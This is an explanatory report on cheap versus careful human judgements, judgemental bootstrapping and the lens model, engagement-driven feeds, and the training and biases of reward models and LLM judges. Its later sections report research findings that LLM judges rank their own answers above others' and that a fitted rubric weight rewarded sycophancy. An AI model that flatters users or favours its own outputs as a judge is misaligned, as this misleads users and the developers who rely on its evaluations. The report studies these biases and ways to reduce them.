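Better knowledge of the world solves only part of the 2018 problem, as the clairvoyant model's poor score shows. To predict what a particular person will conclude, a model also has to account for what that person tends to miss, what they care about and how confident they become. Learning this still requires several careful judgements from the same person and a record of how long each one took.

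### How to spend 100 hours

Suppose a site wants to estimate the average quality of a large catalogue of lectures and can pay for 100 hours of human work. That is enough for 20 five-hour checks or 12,000 thirty-second guesses. Suppose also that careful scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across lectures. Quick guesses are 1 point too high on average, and the gap between a lecture's quick and careful scores has a standard deviation of 1 point.

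With careful checks alone, the estimate will typically be off by 2/√20, or 0.45 points. With quick guesses alone it will be off by 1 point, and buying more guesses won't help. But the site could give up one check and spend the five hours on quick guesses for 600 lectures, then have careful checkers look at 19 of those lectures, chosen at random. It would take the average of the 600 guesses and subtract the average overstatement found in the 19. Survey statisticians have long used this method, which they call two-phase or double sampling. *Two-phase random sampling*, a textbook chapter, describes estimating the carbon in an area's soil from many cheap sensor readings and a few laboratory measurements. Its variance formula, adapted to the lectures, gives

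variance ≈ 4/600 + (1 − 19/600) × 1/19 ≈ 0.058

The typical error is the square root, or 0.24 points. Careful checks alone would need about 350 hours to do as well.

How good do the quick guesses have to be? Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived a general rule for a scheme in which every item gets a cheap rating and has a fixed chance of also getting a costly one. If a costly rating costs *c* times as much as a cheap one, the mixture wins when

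mean squared gap < *c*/(*c* + 1) × variance of the careful scores

The mean squared gap here is 1² + 1² = 2, because it includes the constant overstatement. The limit is 600/601 × 4, or just under 4. The site would get a gap of 4 by giving every lecture the catalogue's true average, so guesses this cheap are worth buying unless they are about as uninformative as that. The best share of lectures to check is √(1/600 × 2/(4 − 2)), or about 4%. That means roughly 470 guesses and 19 checks, close to the simple swap. Quick guesses alone would do better than the swap only if their average bias were under about a quarter of a point, and the site couldn't know that without checking some lectures.

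The calculation changes if the site wants to train a model that scores individual lectures. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model first on unreliable labels and then on correct ones, pricing a correct label at a notional $1 and an unreliable one at 10 cents. The best way to spend the money depended on the budget:

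- Up to $64, it was best to buy only unreliable labels, because the correct ones were too few to train on.
- At $256 to $512, a mixture was best. At about $257, the model reached 77% accuracy when nine in ten of its labels were unreliable.
- From about $1,000 upwards, correct labels began to win, and at about $4,100 the best choice was to buy nothing else.

Twenty careful checks equal a $20 budget here, which would suggest spending everything on quick guesses. That advice may not apply to the lectures, because Mallen and Belrose's unreliable labels came from a small language model trained on 8,000 correct answers, whereas hurried viewers may all be misled by the same polished delivery.

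More capable models may need far fewer labels. When Mallen and Belrose trained GPT-4o mini on exam questions, ten correct examples were enough for 92% accuracy, and adding unreliable labels was never worthwhile. The model could presumably already answer most of the questions and only needed to be shown the task. Twenty careful verdicts might be enough to train a model to judge how much a lecture's errors should count against its score, but only if the model can already spot those errors.

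### Clicks and stated preferences

Online platforms have run a version of this experiment with billions of clicks and very few considered opinions. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that tries to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay.

The user in their model has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences are the ones that count. Each item is worth *v* to the reflective side while it is still interested, and the time an item takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability *q*, so on average it wants 1/(1 − *q*) items. But each item also has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive side, which then moves straight on to the next one. Once the reflective side has had enough,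 the user therefore views another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which wastes *W*:

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective side doesn't open the site at all. With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, making the content harder to resist has the following effect:

| Chance that an item hooks the user (*p*) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
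|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Viewing time doubles as the benefit disappears, and then the user suddenly quits. If the platform had instead kept *p* at 0 and raised *q* to 0.9, making the content interesting for longer, the user would also have viewed ten items but gained a net benefit of 10. The platform can't distinguish these cases by session length.

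In the model, some impulsive appeal can be good for the user. If more gripping items are also worth more, so that *v* = 2 + *p*, the user is best off when *p* is about 0.55. A platform that maximises viewing would raise *p* to about 0.9, where the user's net benefit is again zero. The platform can use a few considered judgements to interpret its abundant clicks and decide where to stop. If users rate how worthwhile each visit was after it ends, and the ratings rise with the length of the visit and then fall, the content is probably valuable but too hard to put down. The platform could also ask users how long they had wanted to stay and compare this with how long they stayed.

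*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examines how far engagement departs from what people say they want, using a study of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

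Overall, people wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted the engagement-ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24), and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards (0.17). Twitter's experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so extra time was a poor guide to whether people wanted more of the political content.

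Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person had wanted them. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mainly by removing tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Re-ranking so few tweets can't show what a platform could do with all the tweets it has. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. More fundamentally, answering "yes", "no" or "indifferent" to twenty tweets in a row is a series of quick judgements, so the audit compares instant reactions with a moment's thought. People might answer differently after an hour's reflection on what they want from social media.

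Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, used a more general kind of stated preference. They asked 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to detect these values in posts. The values in posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' own values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. For the values that the feed promoted, the correlation was −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

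Posts that people liked or reposted tended to fit their stated values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Posts they replied to fitted much less well (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies were rare, so the reply figures are uncertain, and the study didn't test whether replying causes the feed to promote unwelcome posts. Still, a platform could get closer to its users' stated values by choosing better quick signals, without collecting any slow ones. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

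## Why a model of a judge can outperform the judge

When a verdict is a prediction about something that later comes to light, such as a diagnosis or a bankruptcy, a model of the judge can be more accurate than the judge. This can happen even if the model has learned from nothing but the judge's own past predictions. Psychologists call the practice of replacing a judge with such a model *judgemental bootstrapping*, because the judges seem to pull themselves up by their own bootstraps. (It has nothing to do with the resampling method that statisticians call bootstrapping.)

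Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used personality-test results to rate 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to find the weighted sum of the test's 11 scores that best matched that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

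Of the 29 equations, 25 predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they imitated. The gain was small, with an average correlation of 0.31 for the equations and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted the equations to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still predicted better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons. The task had seemed hard for equations because, according to clinical lore, psychosis shows up in patterns across several scores, which a weighted sum can't represent.

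A tired or bored psychologist may give different answers to the same case, and this random variation can only make predictions worse. An equation removes the variation, but it also leaves out anything useful that the psychologist does beyond adding up the scores.

### The lens model equation

The *lens model*, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, describes a judge who has to infer an outcome from imperfect clues, or *cues*. Its equation separates the two effects:

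r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the verdicts and the outcomes.
- Re is the predictability of the outcome, its correlation with the best possible weighted sum of the cues.
- Rs is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the verdicts and the weighted sum that fits them best.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high if the judge weights the cues roughly as the outcome requires.
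- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from the formula in the right direction, perhaps because of a fact that isn't among the cues.

The equation can be derived by scaling the verdicts and the outcomes to have a variance of 1 and splitting each into its weighted sum and a remainder. Regression makes the remainders uncorrelated with the cues, so the correlation between verdicts and outcomes has only two nonzero terms. The weighted sums have standard deviations of Re and Rs and correlate at G, which gives the first term. The remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²) and correlate at C, which gives the second.

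The model of the judge is the judge's weighted sum without the remainder, so its accuracy is simply G·Re. Suppose G is 0.9, Re is 0.8 and Rs is 0.7. The model's accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the judge's is 0.504 + 0.428 × C:

| C | Judge's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

When C is 0.1, the judge's departures from the formula are mostly noise, so removing them helps a lot. When C is 0.6, the departures contain enough valid information that the judge outperforms the formula despite being inconsistent.

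For Goldberg's psychologists, C averaged only 0.08. Their consistency averaged 0.77, so a model of them could remove some noise, but its accuracy was limited because even the best weighted sum of the test scores correlated at only 0.46 with the diagnoses.

Averaging several judges' ratings also removes noise, and it keeps the valid information that a formula would discard. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model. An equation fitted to that average scored slightly lower, at 0.33, but it can rate a new case without 29 people having to read it. Goldberg therefore suggested modelling the group's average when experts' time is scarce.

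### What the expert contributes

The psychologist Robyn Dawes at first thought that bootstrapping worked because the equation extracted an expert's sound principles from erratic behaviour. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, withdrew this explanation with the words "I was wrong." For each of several prediction tasks, a research assistant had built 10,000 equations with random weights. The only constraint was that each weight had to point in the right direction, so that a higher exam score, for instance, counted in a student's favour. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), also by Dawes, compares them with the experts and with equations that gave every cue the same weight:

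| Correlation with the outcome | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

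Equal weights did better than the models of the judges every time, and random weights did about as well or better in most of the tasks. The experts' weights were therefore no better than other sensible weights. The models' advantage over the judges came from applying a sensible set of weights without noise.

The exact weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to agree. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80, although the weights are reversed. A weighted sum can also approximate an outcome that was calculated another way. In the ellipse task, the experimenters calculated each value by multiplying pairs of features (size, elongation and greyness) and adding the products, yet a plain sum of the features came very close. But a weighted sum works well only if a higher value on each cue points the same way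 whatever the other cues are.

Someone still has to choose the cues and know whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome, and Dawes thought experts were good at this. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and rated the overall severity. The ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived. An equation using the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival, but its weights came from the survival data, not the doctors' ratings.

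### How often the models win

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that bootstrapping usually improves on an expert's accuracy, but often only slightly. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covered 259 task settings, in which the judges' accuracy averaged 0.55 and their models' averaged 0.64. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies that let people learn from feedback. The models did better in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by an average of 0.07.

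| Average gain from using the model | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Kaufmann and Wittmann | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The second figure for experts has a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10, so the true gain could be zero. These estimates may also slightly overstate the models' advantage, because most of them don't come from tests on new cases. But when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the data for measurement error and similar problems, the average gain rose to 0.23 and was slightly larger for experts than for novices, so it is unclear how much expertise matters.

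The lens model suggests why experts might be harder to beat. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, which suggests that experts used information the researchers had left out or combined the cues in ways that a weighted sum misses. When judges had to find or infer the cues themselves, C was also higher, at 0.13 compared with 0.03 when researchers supplied the cues, and the model's average advantage was half as large.

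But judges can also appear to have insight that their models lack because researchers measured the cues poorly. In a study that Dawes describes, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers correctly classified 74% of the firms and their models 72%, a rare case of judges outperforming their models. Goldberg noticed that a few extreme values dominated many of the ratios. After he rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models did better than the officers they imitated. Predictions from a single ratio, assets to liabilities, were correct for 80% of the firms.

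### Broken legs

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book started the debate about experts and formulas, gave a famous example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that he has just broken his leg. You should ignore the equation, because it has no term for broken legs and couldn't have one for every rare event that might keep a person at home.

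Because such facts are rare, they barely affect C. A judge who noticed every broken leg could still be less accurate overall than the formula, because their judgements of ordinary cases are noisy. The obvious remedy is to use the formula and let a person overrule it in unusual cases.

Overruling a formula in broken-leg cases improves accuracy only if the person can tell real ones from imaginary ones. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. It gets ten broken-leg cases wrong and is right about 80% of the time on the rest. Someone who reverses only those ten predictions adds ten correct answers. If the person instead reverses 100 predictions, including those ten, the formula would have been right in 72 of the other 90 cases and the reversed predictions are right in only 18. The person loses 54 correct answers on those 90 cases and gains only ten from the broken-leg cases. With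 a formula this accurate, overruling it improves accuracy only if more than three in eight of the reversed predictions are real broken-leg cases.

People may see too many exceptions to a formula because its mistakes are memorable. A hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better overall. He also pointed out that exceptions can be unfair. A university that admits a low-scoring applicant for a special talent has to reject someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

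### Agreement about the wrong things

Removing noise leaves shared mistakes in place, as an early study of corn judging illustrates. Experts at the time rated ears of corn in spring to predict the size of the crop. According to *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001), in a study Hughes published in 1917, experts rated 500 ears. They largely agreed with one another, and an equation closely reproduced a typical expert's ratings. But the equation's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield, partly because the experts gave too much weight to ear length.

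Hughes didn't report how accurate the experts were. The equation captured most of what they did, so they could have been much more accurate than the equation only if the small part it missed was unusually informative. That seems unlikely, because *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn* (Love and Wentz, 1917) found that an ear's length, weight and number of rows of kernels were of no real use for predicting yield. Love and Wentz concluded that judges at corn shows couldn't pick out high-yielding ears by appearance.

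In terms of the lens model, the experts had a high Rs, but Re was low because appearance revealed little about yield, and their emphasis on length probably lowered G as well. Following the judging rules more faithfully would not have helped. Yet when prize-winning corn failed to yield well, one prominent promoter of the rules mistook this bias for noise and blamed judges for not following them faithfully.

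A model can at least make a shared mistake visible, as it did with the length of the ears. In another example from Armstrong, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated at 0.49 with how suspicious a patient was, but suspiciousness had almost no correlation with actual assaults (−0.03). An equation fitted to the psychiatrists' predictions would have repeated the error with every patient. The researchers could recognize the error only because they had a record of the assaults.

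### Questions with no outcome to check

Whether a lecture was worth an hour or a punishment was fair can't be checked against a later outcome, as a prediction about a harvest or an assault can. There is little evidence on whether bootstrapping works for such questions. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies that had no outcome data. Kaufmann and Wittmann included four tasks in which accuracy was measured against somebody's opinion, and the models' average advantage there was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25. Even this small advantage depends on a task that does not involve values, which was to judge which of two bags a series of poker chips came from. Without that task, the average would be about −0.02. The largest of the other three involved 40 family doctors deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and the models of the doctors agreed slightly less well with an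 expert on the guidelines than the doctors did.

For some value-laden questions, the only outcome to predict is the judge's verdict. Armstrong describes an equation that predicted the sentences given to sex offenders in New Zealand from 23 features of the offenders and their crimes. Such an equation might show that judges treat similar offenders differently, but matching their sentences can't show that the sentences are just. When the judges' verdicts are the standard, the judges are right by definition, so no model can outperform them.

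A model can still outperform a judge in a more limited sense, by being closer to the judge's usual opinion than the judge's own scores on a given day. Suppose a checker scores a set of lectures twice, far enough apart to have forgotten the first scores, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.6. If the differences are random, the ceiling formula for a single rater gives a correlation of √0.6, or 0.77, between either set and the checker's long-run average. Suppose also that a model's scores correlate at 0.7 with one set. Allowing for the noise in that set, the model's scores must correlate at 0.7/√0.6, or 0.90, with the long-run average, compared with 0.77 for the checker's own scores.

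A model of a judge outperforms the judge whenever it predicts a new verdict better than the judge's earlier verdict on the same case does. A similar effect can let an LLM judge match people better than they match each other. Goldberg reports that simple equations typically predict a judge's ratings about as well as the judge's own repeated ratings do. If so, the equation would be about as good a guide to the judge's usual opinion as a single verdict, and much cheaper.

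A judge's usual opinion might still change with more thought, since averaging doesn't remove bias. In the example, noise accounts for 40% of the variance in the checker's scores and the model for 49%. The remaining 11% reflects something stable that the model misses. It could be a real weakness that the checker notices in certain lectures, or a dislike of certain accents. C would help to distinguish these possibilities, but nobody can calculate it here because the example has no outcome.

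The missing part may be larger for value-laden questions, because the features that matter are hard to quantify. It is easy to count a lecture's sources but hard to quantify whether its main argument begs the question. Some features also count in a lecture's favour in one context and against it in another. Confident delivery makes a sound lecture more useful and a misleading one more harmful, so no fixed weight for confidence is right for both. A model that reads the whole transcript doesn't need anyone to quantify the features in advance, but it still has to learn from the verdicts in its training data which ones matter.

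Consistency can also make a model less accurate than the judge. If the judge's weights point the wrong way, G is negative. With G at −0.3 and the other values from the earlier example (Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.7, C = 0.1), the judge's accuracy is about −0.13 and the model's is −0.24. Armstrong thinks that academic reviewers are biased against surprising findings, and remarks that researchers with such findings should hope the reviewers are unreliable. Cortes and Lawrence saw some value in inconsistent reviewing for the same reason.

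Separating the factual parts of a question from the value-laden ones can avoid some of these problems. Dawes describes how two researchers did this in the 1970s, when Denver's police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides had been arguing for or against particular bullets. The researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and drew up three criteria: stopping an attacker from firing back, avoiding serious injury and not endangering bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these criteria without having to say which was best.

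The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each criterion should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. The top-scoring bullet was better at stopping an attacker than the standard one and less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. The equal weights were a compromise and did not measure how much risk of injury an officer's safety is worth. But they mattered less than the dispute had suggested, because only eight bullets offered a defensible trade-off between stopping power and harm. Every other bullet had an alternative that was at least as good on both counts and better on one.

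## How learned judges are trained and what they pick up

Goldberg and Dawes knew which cues their equations used because somebody had to choose them. A learned judge that reads whole texts picks up cues that nobody chose, so nobody knows which ones it relies on. The cues it picks up depend partly on how developers build it.

### Reward models

To train a reward model, developers collect comparisons, each consisting of a question, two answers and a label showing which answer a rater preferred. The model takes a question and one answer and outputs a single number, *r*. As *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) explains, developers usually connect these numbers to raters' choices with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

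P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. If the rater chose *a*, the loss on that comparison is

loss = −ln σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the rater's choice, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

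Suppose a very simple reward model scores summaries of a lecture using only two features:

*r* = *w*₁ × accuracy + *w*₂ × length

The model's weights on accuracy and length both start at zero. A rater prefers summary *a*, which is one unit more accurate than *b* and one unit longer. The model gives *a* a 50% chance of being preferred (P = 0.5), so the loss is 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is −(1 − P) times the difference in that feature, or −0.5 for both. With a step size of 0.4, each weight rises from 0 to 0.2. Summary *a* now leads by 0.4 points, its predicted chance rises to 60%, and the loss falls to 0.51. The update rewards length as much as accuracy because the label records only which summary the rater preferred.

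Only differences between scores affect the loss. Adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, so a high score shows only that an answer would probably beat a lower-scoring answer to the same question, not that the answer is good.

The main cost of training a learned judge is the labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rate for human labelling that comes to about $4.20 for a comparison of typical length, so 10,000 comparisons would cost about $42,000. Once trained, the model can score each new answer in a single reading.

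### Prompted judges

Developers can use an LLM as a judge without collecting labels to train it. They write instructions, add the question and the answers, and get back a verdict, often with an explanation. The practice spread quickly after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The paper described judges that pick the better of two answers, judges that grade one answer at a time, and judges that are also given a reference solution.

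Comparing answers in pairs takes more judgements than grading each one. Six answers need six grades but 15 comparisons, or 30 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Feng and colleagues ran all 30 for each of 650 questions. They estimated that these 19,500 comparisons cost under $7 with a cheap model, while people would need about 100 days of round-the-clock work, at a cost of about $82,000. Even with a more expensive model, Claude Opus 4.6, reading the same material would cost only about $190 at the April 2026 price of $5 per million tokens (word fragments). The estimate for people assumes fairly quick judgements, at about seven minutes per comparison.

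Judges that all score high on one kind of question can differ widely on another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges. On Zheng and colleagues' questions, where the labels are people's preferences, agreement with the labels ranged from 79% to 85%. On the JudgeBench benchmark, where one answer is objectively correct, it ranged from 65% to 96%. GPT-4o scored 83% on the first and 67% on the second.

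Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the preference questions, κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap between κ and percentage agreement to chance, but chance can't explain all of it. If a third of verdicts would match by chance, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.78. Another likely reason is that the percentages leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while κ seems to include them. Judges may therefore be much worse at recognising when two answers are about equally good than at picking a clear winner.

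### Rubric judges

A rubric judge receives an answer and a criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. A program then adds up the points, subtracting some for faults. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes HealthBench, which tests medical chatbots on 5,000 conversations using 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. People wrote those criteria, which is the main expense. Checking each criterion separately also makes the judge more expensive to run. It avoids the leniency that Liao and colleagues found with long rulebooks, but Pombal and colleagues found that it slightly increased models' preference for their own answers.

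A rubric can favour long answers even if it never mentions length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which 90% of the rubric weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something. Longer answers met more of these but did no better on criteria that reward an answer for leaving something out.

Developers can also combine a rubric with preference labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a weight for each criterion to a model's preferences, much as Goldberg fitted equations to psychologists' ratings. The labelling model was following written principles that discourage sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so sycophancy raised a response's score. This would have been hard to notice in an ordinary reward model, but here the developers could see the weight and penalise sycophancy instead. That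 change made the trained models less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

### Why a good fit doesn't settle the rule

Suppose that in every training comparison the better summary is one unit more accurate and one unit longer. Any two weights that add up to 2 then fit the labels equally well, with a loss of 0.13. They disagree only about a new pair in which the more accurate summary is one unit shorter:

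| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Chance given to the better summary in training | Chance given to the better summary in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

Testing the model on more pairs of the original kind would not reveal the difference. Training wouldn't necessarily favour accuracy either, because each weight changes in proportion to the difference in its feature between the two summaries. If the preferred summary had been three units longer, the weight on length would have grown three times as fast.

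Real datasets contain short, accurate answers, which push the judge's weights for length and accuracy apart. How far they do so depends on the raters. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, longer answers are overrepresented among the preferred answers in preference datasets. Some deserve to win because they are more complete, but others may have won because their length impressed a hurried rater. If raters choose answers for their length, they introduce label error that more labels from the same raters won't reduce.

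Fluency raises the same problem for judges not trained on preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) discusses evidence that LLM judges favour text that is predictable to them, so they may reward familiar wording over factual accuracy.

### Order and length

The easiest way to catch an LLM judge using an irrelevant cue is to swap the order of the two answers it compares. Norman and colleagues did this and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8 for GPT-5.4 and 19 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen almost always gave the same verdict when shown the same pair in the same order again, so repeating the question would not have exposed this bias. The models' built-in reasoning was switched off, and judges that reason at length may behave differently.

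A judge that favours neither position on average can still pick a different winner when the answers are swapped, because shifts towards the first answer and towards the second cancel out in the average. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping two summaries changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, when the judge had to choose one. GPT-OSS-120B had departed from an even split by less than 4 points in Norman and colleagues' test. Claude Haiku 4.5 had departed by about 4 points in that test, but it strongly favoured whichever summary came second in *BayesJudge* (2026). A developer therefore can't assume that a judge with little position bias on one task will have little on another.

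Feng and colleagues compared models with people. Their easy pairs came from models of very different ability, and their hard pairs came from a single model:

| Share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts after a swap | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Graduate students | 15% | 33% |

A different student judged each order, so the students' figures include disagreements between people. Gemini was more consistent with itself than two students were with each other, but GPT-5-Chat was less consistent on the hard pairs. Having the model write a rubric once for each question and reuse it for every pair reduced inconsistency by 16%.

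Developers can ask for a verdict in both orders and record a tie if the two conflict, which doubles the number of verdicts needed. They can also randomise the order. Randomising is enough for estimating an average over many comparisons, because it turns the bias into noise, but any single verdict may still depend on which answer came first.

Length seems to affect LLM judges' verdicts much less than it used to. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. In Norman and colleagues' 2026 test, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But the test used only one set of instructions, and the correlation didn't control for the quality of the answers.

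*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models for length bias using short and long versions of correct answers to school maths problems, which averaged 171 and 477 words. A good reward model should prefer either version to a wrong answer equally often. An older model chose correct answers over wrong ones much more reliably when the correct answers were long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, had the opposite one and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

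Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, which reduced the accuracy of the five reward models they tested by an average of 22.6%. The models often scored confident wrong answers above these hedged correct ones, whereas a rater might reasonably prefer the more direct answer when both are correct. Reward models score each answer separately, so they can't favour the first of two answers, but the order of the options within a multiple-choice question still affected their scores.

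Some of these effects are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's activations for long answers, subtracted the average for short ones, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model produced a score. This reduced the length effect without noticeably harming overall accuracy. The same method worked for hedging, but not for agreement with the user, which they could not separate from useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting for length alone may lead a model to rely more on other cues, such as confidence.

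### Do models favour their own answers?

In Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = average rank from the seven other models − rank from the model that wrote it

The average gap was 1.22 places, and all eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did. Part of the gap arises because the other seven models also move their own answers up, which pushes the rest down. If each model raises its own answer by *d* places, the measured gap is *d* + *d*/7, so *d* is about 1.07, which is still a large effect in a ranking of eight.

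Because everyone ranks the same answer, a model can't get a high score here just by writing better answers. But the result doesn't show that models recognise their own work, since a model that thinks cautious advice is best will presumably both write cautious answers and rank them highly. Telling the models who had written each answer reduced the effect slightly, by 0.09 places.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, examined whether uncertainty could explain apparent self-preference. Researchers often measure self-preference by counting how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer over a rival's correct one. The judge has already failed these questions, so it may be guessing. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. On one set of reading questions, Llama 4 Scout voted for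 its own wrong answers 35% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers. Across their experiments, which mostly used older models, uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the effects were no longer statistically significant.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Without labels saying who had made each selection, self-preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. But labelling a selection as "your own" rather than another model's raised its score by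 about 0.4 points, whether or not the label was true.

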